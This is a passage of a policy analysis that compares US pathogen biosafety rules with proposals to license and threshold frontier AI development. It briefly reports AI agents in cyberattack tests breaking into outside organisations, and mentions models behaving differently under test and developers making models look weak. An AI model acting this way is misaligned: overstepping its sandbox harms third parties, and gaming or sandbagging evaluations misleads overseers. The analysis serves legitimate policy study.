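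Changes to an existing registration can be slow too. GAO found in 2017 that simple amendments, such as adding staff, took weeks or a few months, while adding laboratory space could take a year or more. One laboratory lost a research grant because approval for the work took over a year. Inspection reports have become faster. In 2016 CDC issued 27 percent of its reports later than its target of 30 business days, and one took 224. By 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program as a whole met the target for 88 percent of its reports and took 19 days on average.

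Security also costs money. About 40 percent of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds to pay for security improvements that the rules required. More than a fifth said the rules had affected their ability to work with scientists elsewhere. Anderson-Samways and Acharya quote the survey from Morse's review.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using a common hospital bacterium that isn't a select agent as a comparison. After 2002, the field had more papers and more new authors, and it did not become concentrated in a few powerful institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before.

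The rules should not be blamed for all of that increase, because the government also greatly expanded spending on biodefence in the same years. A sudden rise in funding can by itself lower output per dollar, since money arrives faster than people can be trained and laboratories finished. The extra funding probably also hid some of the rules' negative effect on the number of papers. Morse reviewed the wider evidence five years later and found it contradictory.

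A former inspector said that most researchers avoid select agents because of the rules, and gave the example of a professor of infectious diseases at her institution. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. Those that withdrew in 2023 and 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean that their research had moved on or that working with the agents was no longer worth the trouble. The decline also has a benefit for biosecurity, because each laboratory that destroys its anthrax leaves one fewer place from which anthrax can escape.

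### Proposals to license AI developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, brought this programme into the AI debate as an unusual example of rules that apply during development. One option in the paper was a licence that frontier developers would need for their work and could lose if they failed to keep that work safe. Others made similar suggestions around that time. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, told the US Senate that AI models should be regulated like cars or aeroplanes, and GovAI listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety on openly released models. Hyperdimensional criticised both Amodei and GovAI for offering little public evidence of the biological danger they described.

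Anderson-Samways and Acharya supported a development licence only for the highest-risk models, and doubted that it would come soon. Congress had tightened the select agent rules only after terrorist attacks, and they thought governments might likewise wait for a "warning shot" before regulating AI development as strictly.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, but didn't require them to get its permission. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

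### Harm during testing in 2026

Something like a warning shot came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, 2026). The research organisation METR (2026) investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

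At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three outside organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches happened during badly configured tests dating back to April. Both companies paused some of their work.

In 2023 the case for regulating AI development rested mostly on harms that might happen. These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, before any customer uses it. Requiring a licence to sell AI services would not have helped, because the developers were not selling the models.

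A licence to develop would have helped only if it had included the right conditions. Dugway was subject to the select agent rules and still shipped live anthrax for more than a decade. In each case, people relied on a safeguard that wasn't working. At Dugway it was the treatment that should have killed the spores, and in the AI tests it was the separation between the test and the outside world. The useful condition would have been for someone with no stake in the result to check that safeguard before the work began.

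Select agent inspectors can check a laboratory before the first vial arrives, and its rooms then stay much the same for years. AI developers may set up a new test environment in an afternoon, so a regulator couldn't inspect every one in advance. It would probably have to approve a developer's general method for isolating tests and then make surprise checks on particular cases. The developer's precautions would also have to suit the worst result it could reasonably expect from a test, because the model will already have been running by the time the developer knows the result.

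### Objections to licensing development

Licences can protect the companies that already have them. An established developer can pay lawyers and survive a long wait, while a new competitor may run out of money. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would limit the licence to the highest-risk models partly for this reason. The biological evidence is mildly encouraging, since Dias and colleagues found no concentration of research in a few institutions. But delay would do far more damage in AI. If a company had applied in 2019, the year OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2, and got its answer in 2024, GPT-4 would have come out while it waited. A legal deadline for decisions would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when officials miss it, and automatic approval and automatic refusal would both be bad choices.

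Hyperdimensional raises the separate problem that it's unclear what the government would be licensing. One question it raises is whether the legal threshold should fall by 10 percent if a better design lets a developer train the same model with 10 percent less computation. It also gives the example of CodonBERT, a model that designs genetic sequences of the kind used in some vaccines. Training it would cost about $1,000 on rented computers, and no regulator could license every project of that size.

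Most of this objection concerns licences for individual models, but a licence can instead cover an organisation, as the select agent certificate does. That certificate lists the organisation's agents, rooms, staff and planned work. An AI developer's certificate could similarly list its data centres, the people who can access the model's parameters, and its planned training runs and tests. The government would then need to decide only which organisations are large or dangerous enough to register, which is still difficult but comes up less often. The certificate would need frequent amendments, however. A select agent laboratory files about four a year, and an AI developer changes its plans much more often. Officials would have to allow small changes without review to avoid holding up the work. The objection still holds for small specialised models such as CodonBERT, which this kind of licence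 would not cover.

A licence could also slow down people who work on defences. Two of the three officials interviewed for *Catching bugs* worried about this in biology, and one said that other CDC rules had held up urgent research on COVID-19. In AI, licensing could delay outside researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in models and security teams that use models to find flaws before attackers do. The select agent rules partly address this problem by letting laboratories ask the programme to exempt a weakened strain. If the programme agrees, it publishes the exemption so that others can use it. An AI regulator could do the same for models that tests have shown to lack the dangerous ability. Researchers who need the dangerous version would still need a licence, and the regulator could avoid delaying them only if it had enough staff to decide quickly.

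Hyperdimensional would rather set standards where people use AI. For instance, the government could require medical devices to use only models that meet a minimum standard, or forbid its own agencies to buy models that fall below one. These rules would be easier to enforce because the agencies to apply them already exist. When Hyperdimensional made this case in early 2024, it was reasonable to think that most of the harm would come from use. The July incidents weaken the case considerably, because no medical or purchasing standard would have applied to those tests.

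### The powers closest to a licence

As of October 2026, the United States, China and the European Union do not require developers to get a licence before training a frontier model. China does have something close to a licence for release. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies that offer the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures don't apply to research that stays inside the company.

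The American response to the summer's incidents has so far been weaker. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). New York will require developers to register from November under its RAISE Act, although the act as a whole takes effect only in January 2027 (WXXI News, 2026).

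The European Union has the strongest powers over models that are already available. Under its AI Act (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If a developer breaks the rules or a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

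The Commission can take a model off the market, much as a select agent regulator can suspend a registration, but it has no equivalent of the power to refuse one, because developers don't need its approval before training or release. The act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Once a powerful model is on sale in Europe, its developer must also address risks from its development. But a company could train and test a model for months without releasing it, and the Commission's power to take models off the market would not apply.

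## Lists, safety levels and checklists

Before licensing research, a government has to decide who needs a licence, how carefully they must work, and how inspectors will check. American biosafety rules use a different tool for each decision. The select agent list determines which microbes and toxins the law covers. Biosafety levels set how strictly a laboratory must contain them. Inspectors use checklists to verify that the containment is in place.

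Lists, safety levels and checklists are easy to confuse because they all look like tables of fixed requirements. A laboratory that grows anthrax has to register because anthrax is on the list. Its staff will probably grow the bacteria at biosafety level 3, although a hospital technician might handle a small sample at level 2. An inspector with a checklist will check, among other things, whether the laboratory has two self-closing doors in a row. Each device can fail while the others work. If officials leave a dangerous microbe off the list, for instance, nobody comes to inspect, however good the checklist is.

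Lists and checklists are list-based rules, which apply to named items or fixed criteria regardless of the circumstances. The requirements of a risk-based rule, by contrast, depend on an assessment of each case. Biosafety levels combine list-based and risk-based rules.

### The select agent list and its top tier

For most of its first decade, the Select Agent Program treated every agent on its list as equally dangerous. In 2010, President Obama ordered officials to rank the agents and consider shortening the list. A 2012 regulation created Tier 1, which the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) defines as the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for severe damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* marks 15 of its 63 entries as Tier 1, including anthrax, plague and Ebola.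 Tier 1 also includes foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely harms people but could ruin a country's livestock farmers.

The list also has exceptions. The entry for bird flu, for example, excludes strains that cause little disease, as long as the laboratory can verify that it has one of them. The rules also don't apply to toxins below a set amount, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* doubled for one toxin.

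The Federal Select Agent Program "necessarily focuses on the known", according to the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). It aims to keep would-be attackers away from the easiest sources of a weapon. It works best for existing stocks that pass from one holder to another, because the agent's name and legal status travel with the sample. A list of known stocks should be best at preventing theft, and the programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003, though any thefts that went unnoticed would be missing from that record.

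### The four biosafety levels

Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and staff can work with them on an open bench. At level 2 the laboratory restricts access during the work, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for anything that might splash or create a fine spray. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* says level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled. Staff at this level need special training and supervision by experienced scientists. Level 4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening disease, and its staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out.

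According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a safety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment rather than a property of the microbe, so a laboratory may handle the same organism at different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. The package of measures at each level is fixed. This lets an architect design a level 3 laboratory without knowing which microbes it will hold, and a scientist who changes jobs knows what to expect in the new laboratory.

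The levels also sensibly default to stricter containment for agents that are not yet well understood. A chart from North Dakota State University, based on an earlier edition of the federal biosafety handbook, puts close relatives of a level 4 agent at level 4 until there is enough data to move them. The select agent list has the opposite default, because a new pathogen stays outside the law until officials know enough to add it.

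### How advice becomes a yes-or-no question

The legal link between the advisory handbook and registered laboratories is eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*. It requires a laboratory's biosafety plan to be "commensurate with the risk" of the agent and its intended use, and the laboratory's containment to be "sufficient". The laboratory "should consider" the handbook when writing the plan.

Inspectors cannot judge from any of this whether a particular room is good enough, so they use checklists. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* has 37 that anyone can download, on subjects from staff training to toxin storage.

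The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* turns a broad legal duty to provide "sufficient" containment into eight items that a trained inspector can mostly check by looking. They include two doors, a hands-free sink, sealed floors and walls, and ventilation that draws air inward. The same sentence from the regulation, which sets out the containment duty, appears next to each item. The inspector marks yes, no or not applicable and can add a comment.

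A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some checklist items were still unclear enough to require judgement, and that the inspection team often decided those together. The checklist also mostly covers visible things. The Utah laboratory that shipped live anthrax for a decade had a faulty method for killing spores, which none of the eight items would have revealed.

### The case for fixed rules

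People who have to obey a rule often want it to be specific. In a 2009 survey of American biodefence researchers, 41 percent preferred the clear requirements of the select agent rules to the handbook's more flexible approach, and 88 percent wanted more detail on training than an instruction to do whatever is "appropriate". Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who report the survey, are cautious about it, partly because the source doesn't show what the other 59 percent thought. They also note that researchers have to interpret the handbook on their own, so they may have been complaining that no official would give them an answer. A regulator who assessed each laboratory's risks and then issued clear instructions might have satisfied them too.

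Inspectors should also need less expertise when they work from a checklist, which would be a large advantage in regulating AI. The Select Agent Program is not a good test of this, because most of its inspectors are well qualified.

The best evidence for checklists comes from hospitals. Experts forget steps in complicated tasks, and a surgical checklist from the World Health Organization has reduced deaths around the time of operations in a variety of settings. But surgical teams check their own work and want the patient to live, whereas an inspector checks an organisation that wants to pass. The hospital studies therefore support checklists more for an AI developer's own staff, for example before a risky test, than for enforcement.

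Organisations can prepare for questions they have seen in advance, and former inspectors said that laboratories tidied up before visits they knew about. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that regulators could keep some checklists secret or change them often. But researchers liked the select agent rules because they knew what the rules required, and a secret checklist would take away that clarity. Secrecy is hardly worth this loss for physical safeguards, since a laboratory that installs a second door only to pass inspection still has the door.

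### A relative of anthrax

In the mid-2000s, scientists studied gorillas and chimpanzees in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire that had fallen ill with a disease very like anthrax. They isolated a bacterium of a different species, *Bacillus cereus*, whose ordinary strains live in soil and sometimes cause food poisoning. Because the US select agent list named the anthrax species, it didn't cover the new bacterium, and an American company could have kept a stock without registering, vetting its staff or admitting an inspector.

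CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) closed this gap by adding the bacterium to Tier 1 from October 2016. CDC concluded that the bacterium posed the same threat as anthrax, and worried that it might attract people who wanted to get around the select agent rules. CDC considered the matter urgent enough to skip the usual public consultation before the rule took effect.

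Much of the delay of about ten years probably had scientific rather than bureaucratic causes. Nobody had reported a human case, and CDC relied on recent research to establish how dangerous the bacterium was. A committee of government specialists took up the question in December 2015, and the rule followed within a year. The experts still didn't fully agree. An advisory panel had recommended in a draft report listing the bacterium, but not in Tier 1.

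The gap seems to have done no harm. CDC knew of only one American laboratory with the bacterium, and that laboratory was already registered for Tier 1 agents. But other laboratories may have had it without CDC knowing, because nobody had to tell CDC they held it before it was listed.

Listing every microbe that might turn out to be dangerous would be expensive for laboratories and could hinder research. CDC estimated that holding this bacterium would cost a newly registered laboratory about $37,000 a year, and a laboratory already registered for less dangerous agents $10,000 to $15,000. APHIS removed five agents from its part of the list because the rules limited work on treatments and other countermeasures. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman argue that such lists could even leave a country more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. Their argument is plausible where a disease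 already circulates and scientists need to study it widely, but weaker for an agent that hardly anyone outside a few specialist laboratories has a reason to hold.

### Blurred species and altered microbes

A list of species works only if people can agree where one species ends and the next begins. According to the National Academies, a federal advisory board warned in 2006 that natural variation and deliberate genetic changes both blur those boundaries. Wheeler (2023), in *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists*, calls such lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. The anthrax relative shows how a list can be too specific. Ambiguity can also make people too careful. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a count of thirteen cases by 2016 in which people destroyed whole collections of microbes because they were unsure whether the list covered them. Some of those collections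 might have been useful for public health.

Deliberately altered microbes are harder still to list. The list includes a few, such as reconstructed versions of the 1918 influenza virus and hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses, but officials can add an engineered virus only after someone has made or described it. *Perspective*, a 2025 paper on what biosecurity could learn from computer security, argues that AI tools will make this weakness worse by helping people design new pathogens. It recommends the approach that many security teams now take, which is to assume that an intruder will get past the outer defenses and to keep checking inside them.

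The National Academies committee considered predictions from a virus's genes too unreliable for regulation. It proposed instead that a database could attach a "yellow flag" to genetic sequences that might contribute to a threat. The flag would prompt a closer look without making the sequence illegal to hold. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest an AI version. When a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, evaluators would record the behaviours that came before it and any unusual features of the training, then look for the same signs in new models. This seems more promising for AI than it was for viruses, because developers can keep and re-examine earlier versions of a model. It would still miss dangers that appear without those signs.

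### Compute thresholds as lists

AI law does not list dangerous models by name. Its nearest equivalent is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations would trigger extra duties in Europe but none under the two state laws.

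A threshold based on training computation is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. This gives regulators some warning and lets small companies see at once that the law doesn't apply to them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, accepts that computation is easy to measure but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk.

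The select agent list identifies hazards directly, as with anthrax, whereas a compute threshold relies on training compute, which only tends to accompany the hazard. Better training methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. A finished model can also often give better answers if it computes for longer before replying, and the training figure doesn't include that extra computation.

Altered models pose a problem much like that of altered microbes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one with published parameters, using a tiny fraction of that amount. The altered model may be far more dangerous than the original, but the law will not treat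 it as a new model.

European law uses a threshold of training computation to decide where an investigation starts, but officials can depart from it in either direction. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

### AI Safety Levels and capability thresholds

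In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

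A 2024 revision made Anthropic's AI safety levels more like the biosafety levels they were modeled on. Each level became a package of safeguards, much as a biosafety level is a set of equipment and practices. Separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed the next package. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic first applied the level 3 package in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution.

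Other developers use capability thresholds without the biological names. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds for biological and similar weapons as of May 2025 and found that most were variations on one idea, a model that significantly helps people without much scientific training. The details vary more than this suggests.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
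|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science background | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause mass casualties much more easily | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |

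The baseline in the last column can change whether a model crosses the threshold. If a developer compares each new model with whatever else is available at the time, each may add only a little to the one before, so none ever crosses the threshold even though together they have become very dangerous. Using the tools of a fixed year as the baseline prevents this, but that baseline becomes outdated. By 2026, a comparison with the tools of 2021 counts as dangerous a good deal of help that people can already get from older models. The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

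The forum also admits that no one has defined how much help is "significant". A biosafety inspector can check that a laboratory has the required number of doors, but the people who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold have to weigh several kinds of evidence, and the forum says it is still unclear which combination is enough. These thresholds have the form of a list-based rule, but applying them takes nearly as much judgement as a risk assessment would, and the company that wants to release the model usually makes that judgement.

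OpenAI has two main thresholds, High and Critical. In February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, again as a precaution. In September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began to release Astra two days later but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the highest threshold therefore restricted who could use some of the model's abilities but didn't prevent its release.

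Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Capability thresholds still matter to its decisions. In June, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true, since a model might greatly help a capable group without helping it invent something new. However, an outsider can't tell from the wording how much more help would have put the model over the threshold.

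### What an AI level rests on

Biosafety levels work because scientists usually know how a microbe infects people, and each level's measures block known routes of infection. The microbe also stays much the same while the laboratory works with it, so ventilation chosen for an airborne microbe will still be the right precaution later.

A developer has much weaker grounds for assigning a level to a model. Its evidence comes mainly from evaluations, which show what the testers got the model to do. Other people may get it to do more by writing better instructions, training it further, or connecting it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology allows for this, because a model can cross it if added tools and equipment would let the model make a dangerous agent without human help. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

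A biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. An AI safety level could likewise apply to a model together with its tools, users and task, rather than to the model alone. The same model might need modest safeguards when it answers schoolchildren's questions and very strict ones when it runs an automated laboratory. This approach can't help much with open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls the tools or the task.

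A benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, does a different job from the select agent checklists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya nevertheless give testing models on the Machiavelli benchmark, which measures antisocial behaviour, as an example of a checklist standard. Inspectors already know that anthrax is dangerous, and they use the select agent checklists to check safeguards such as doors. An AI benchmark is used to identify the hazard itself, so a mistake in it can put a model at the wrong level before anyone has looked at a safeguard.

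### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified shows how such a mistake can arise. It consists of 500 real programming problems, with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. Developers quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped select the problems, published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

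The audit found two faults that push the score in opposite directions. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could do well from memory. Of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited because models often failed them, at least 59.4 percent (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model could solve one of those problems correctly and still fail, while one that remembered the expected answer might pass. As scores approached the top, it became hard to know whether a further gain meant more skill or more memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

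Nobody's safety depended directly on this test, but a law might easily have relied on one like it. If a 2024 statute had required stronger safeguards for any model that solved 80 percent of the problems, one developer could have reached that threshold by accident because its training data contained the answers, while another could have stayed below it partly because the tests used to grade solutions were wrong. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would also have had a reason to make its model look weak.

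If a developer trains a model on the questions of a safety test, the model may pass without being any safer. Pathogen rules have no real equivalent of this problem. Laboratories may tidy up before an inspection, but they can't make a microbe look harmless by preparing it for a test. A second door is a real safeguard even if the laboratory built it only to pass the inspection.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that publishing a test of dangerous behaviour also creates a risk that someone will use it to train a model to behave as badly as possible. They would keep the most sensitive tests private. Secrecy is easier to justify for these tests than for a list of laboratory doors and sinks, but it means that outsiders have to trust whoever runs the tests. A law could reduce the problem by describing the dangerous ability in general terms and letting a technical body choose the tests and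 replace them when they stop being useful.

### What fixed rules can do for AI

Fixed rules are most useful for AI where the right precaution doesn't depend on exactly what the model can do. An inspector can ask whether a developer logs access to its model's parameters, or whether an independent person checked a test environment before the test began, and expect a yes or a no. A checklist of such questions would cover known hazards, and a developer would find it hard to pass without becoming safer.

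Fixed rules can also spare most people from oversight. Select agent inspectors don't check research on the common cold, and an AI regulator shouldn't spend time on a hospital that trains a small model to plan nurses' shifts. A compute threshold exempts such projects without anyone having to assess them. It shouldn't automatically exempt small models trained on dangerous biological data, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to their hazard. Those models need a separate criterion, such as the kind of data used to train them.

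The biosafety levels offer a better default for a new frontier model than the select agent list does. If the model's predecessor needed strict safeguards, the new model would start with the same ones, and the developer would have to produce evidence before relaxing them. The bird flu exception similarly puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, which is exempt from the rules only if it can verify that its strain is mild.

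## Assessing the risk of each project

Rules based on a fixed list work badly for a virus that nobody has made yet, because no official could have listed it. Under a risk-based rule, somebody assesses each project by describing the planned work, estimating what could go wrong and proposing precautions. The legal requirements depend on that assessment.

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all regulate some biological research this way, but they use the assessment for different purposes. In Canada and the UK, it mainly determines which precautions a laboratory must take. Under the US policy of July 2026, it determines whether the government may fund the work at all. Scientists in the US therefore have a stronger reason to call a risk small, because they may lose the project if they report it, whereas scientists in Canada may have to add safeguards.

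### Canada's licence and plan

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for laboratory work with microbes that cause disease in people, regardless of who funds the work. The act sorts microbes into four risk groups by the danger they pose to an infected person and to the public, and the licence requirement applies to the top three. It names many microbes, but it also covers any unnamed one that fits the description of one of those three groups. A company that creates a new virus therefore has to work out which group the virus belongs to, even if officials have never heard of it.

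Anderson-Samways and Acharya explain that to get a licence, an organisation must assess the risks of its research, including dual-use risks, and plan how to control them, from the design of the work to the use and publication of its results. Suppose a team wants to learn why one strain of flu spreads poorly. Its plan might name a colleague outside the team to check the results for anything that would help someone make the strain spread better, and to read each paper before the team submits it. Officials can judge whether that arrangement is sensible without predicting what the experiments will find.

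Canada also keeps a short list of agents under stricter rules, including security clearance for the people who handle them. These agents account for only about 0.2 percent of regulated work. A gap in this list does less damage than a gap in the American one, such as the missing relative of anthrax, because working with a dangerous microbe still requires a licence even if the Canadian list omits it.

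Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer the Canadian system, though they think it is probably far from perfect. They rely on expert commentary and a comparison by US government auditors. This evidence supports the system's design better than any claim about its results. It does not show that Canadian laboratories have fewer accidents, or that officials can tell a careful plan from one that is only well written.

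### Britain's assessment before genetic modification

British law applies the same idea to a technique, genetic modification. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who wants to alter a microbe in a laboratory must first assess the risk to people and the environment. The assessment considers the original microbe, the new genetic material and how the two might interact. It determines which of four classes the work belongs to, each with its own containment measures. Work in the two highest classes can't begin until the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, consents.

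These regulations are mainly about accidents. A laboratory has to assess what would happen if its altered microbe escaped, but research on a harmless microbe can still produce a dangerous method. For example, a team might develop a way to hide a gene from the immune system and test it in a virus that can't make anyone ill. The experiment would belong in a low risk class, although someone could later use the method on a worse virus. People interviewed for a 2017 review identified no specific British law on dual-use research of this kind. Britain does have an anti-terrorism law on the security of dangerous pathogens, but it applies to a set list of them.

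An AI regulator could make the opposite mistake by requiring developers to assess only misuse. Most capability thresholds concern what users might do with a model, but the harm in July 2026 came from agents that their own developer was testing, which such a rule would not have covered.

### American funding policy from 2012 to 2024

In 2011, two NIH-funded research projects on H5N1 bird flu brought the term "gain of function" into American policy debates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. The scientists had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

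In March 2012, a federal policy ordered special reviews of research that would make certain agents more lethal, more transmissible or otherwise more harmful. Officials could then ask for a plan to reduce the risk. If that wasn't enough, they could classify the research as secret or stop funding it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The government revised this approach four times.

| Policy | What prompts a review | Who reviews the project |
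|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of seven dangerous effects, in work with 15 named agents | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same | The scientist and institution, then the funding agency |
| 2017 | Work expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A committee in the funding department |
| 2024 | Dangerous effects in a longer list of agents (Category 1), or work on possible pandemic pathogens (Category 2) | The scientist, institution and funding agency, plus a department committee for Category 2 |
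| 2026 | One of seven outcomes, in work with any harmful biological agent | The scientist, institution and funding agency, plus one federal review body |

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a project needed special review only if it involved both a dangerous effect and one of 15 listed agents, none of which was a coronavirus. The 2017 policy did not use a list, but it applied only to pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

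The 2024 policy covered many more experiments but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Category 2 projects faced more reporting and a higher level of review. COGR, an association of research institutions, told its members to expect to report to NIH twice a year for Category 2 and once a year for Category 1. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public wouldn't get detailed information.

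### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government describes the 2026 policy as a shift "from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, rather than a list of agents.

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

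1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes the creation of mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
2. The agent overcomes useful immunity or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. The agent resists drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent survives longer, spreads more easily or becomes easier to disperse.
5. The agent infects different species or different parts of the body.
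6. A population of people, animals or plants becomes more susceptible to the agent.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't cope with, or large losses to farming. This condition must exclude much ordinary work. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice to test a vaccine, and that changes which species the virus infects. Whether the government may fund the experiment then depends on how much damage the adapted virus could do.

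A separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may fund this work only after a review to make sure it isn't the prohibited kind.

*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces most of the seven outcomes to a 2004 expert report. The effect of meeting the definition has changed since 2012, when a dangerous outcome led to a review and usually to precautions. A substantial risk of such an outcome now rules out federal funding.

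### Who has to decide

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must make the first judgment about whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirm it in writing. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

If the answer is "potentially", the scientist works with a review group at the institution on a first analysis of risks and benefits. This group needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the funding agency is interested in the project, the scientist and the group write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. The plan might include changing the experiment, restricting access to the laboratory or warning a journal before the team submits its paper.

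A single federal review body then studies the documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The limit is 30 days in an emergency or when national security requires a quick answer. The funding agency makes the final decision. Members of the review body may not have conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and a yearly account of its recommendations.

Scientists must keep assessing a project's risk after it is funded. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule is sensible because experiments can produce results that no one anticipated when the project was first assessed.

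The policy only encourages companies that receive no federal money to follow similar procedures, but an official working group will consider firmer rules for them.

The policy also does not cover most computational biology. A scientist may use federal money to design a new virus on a computer unless a foreign partner of concern is involved, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will set up a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. The policy gives this group no deadline and no power to stop anything.

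### When the policy takes effect

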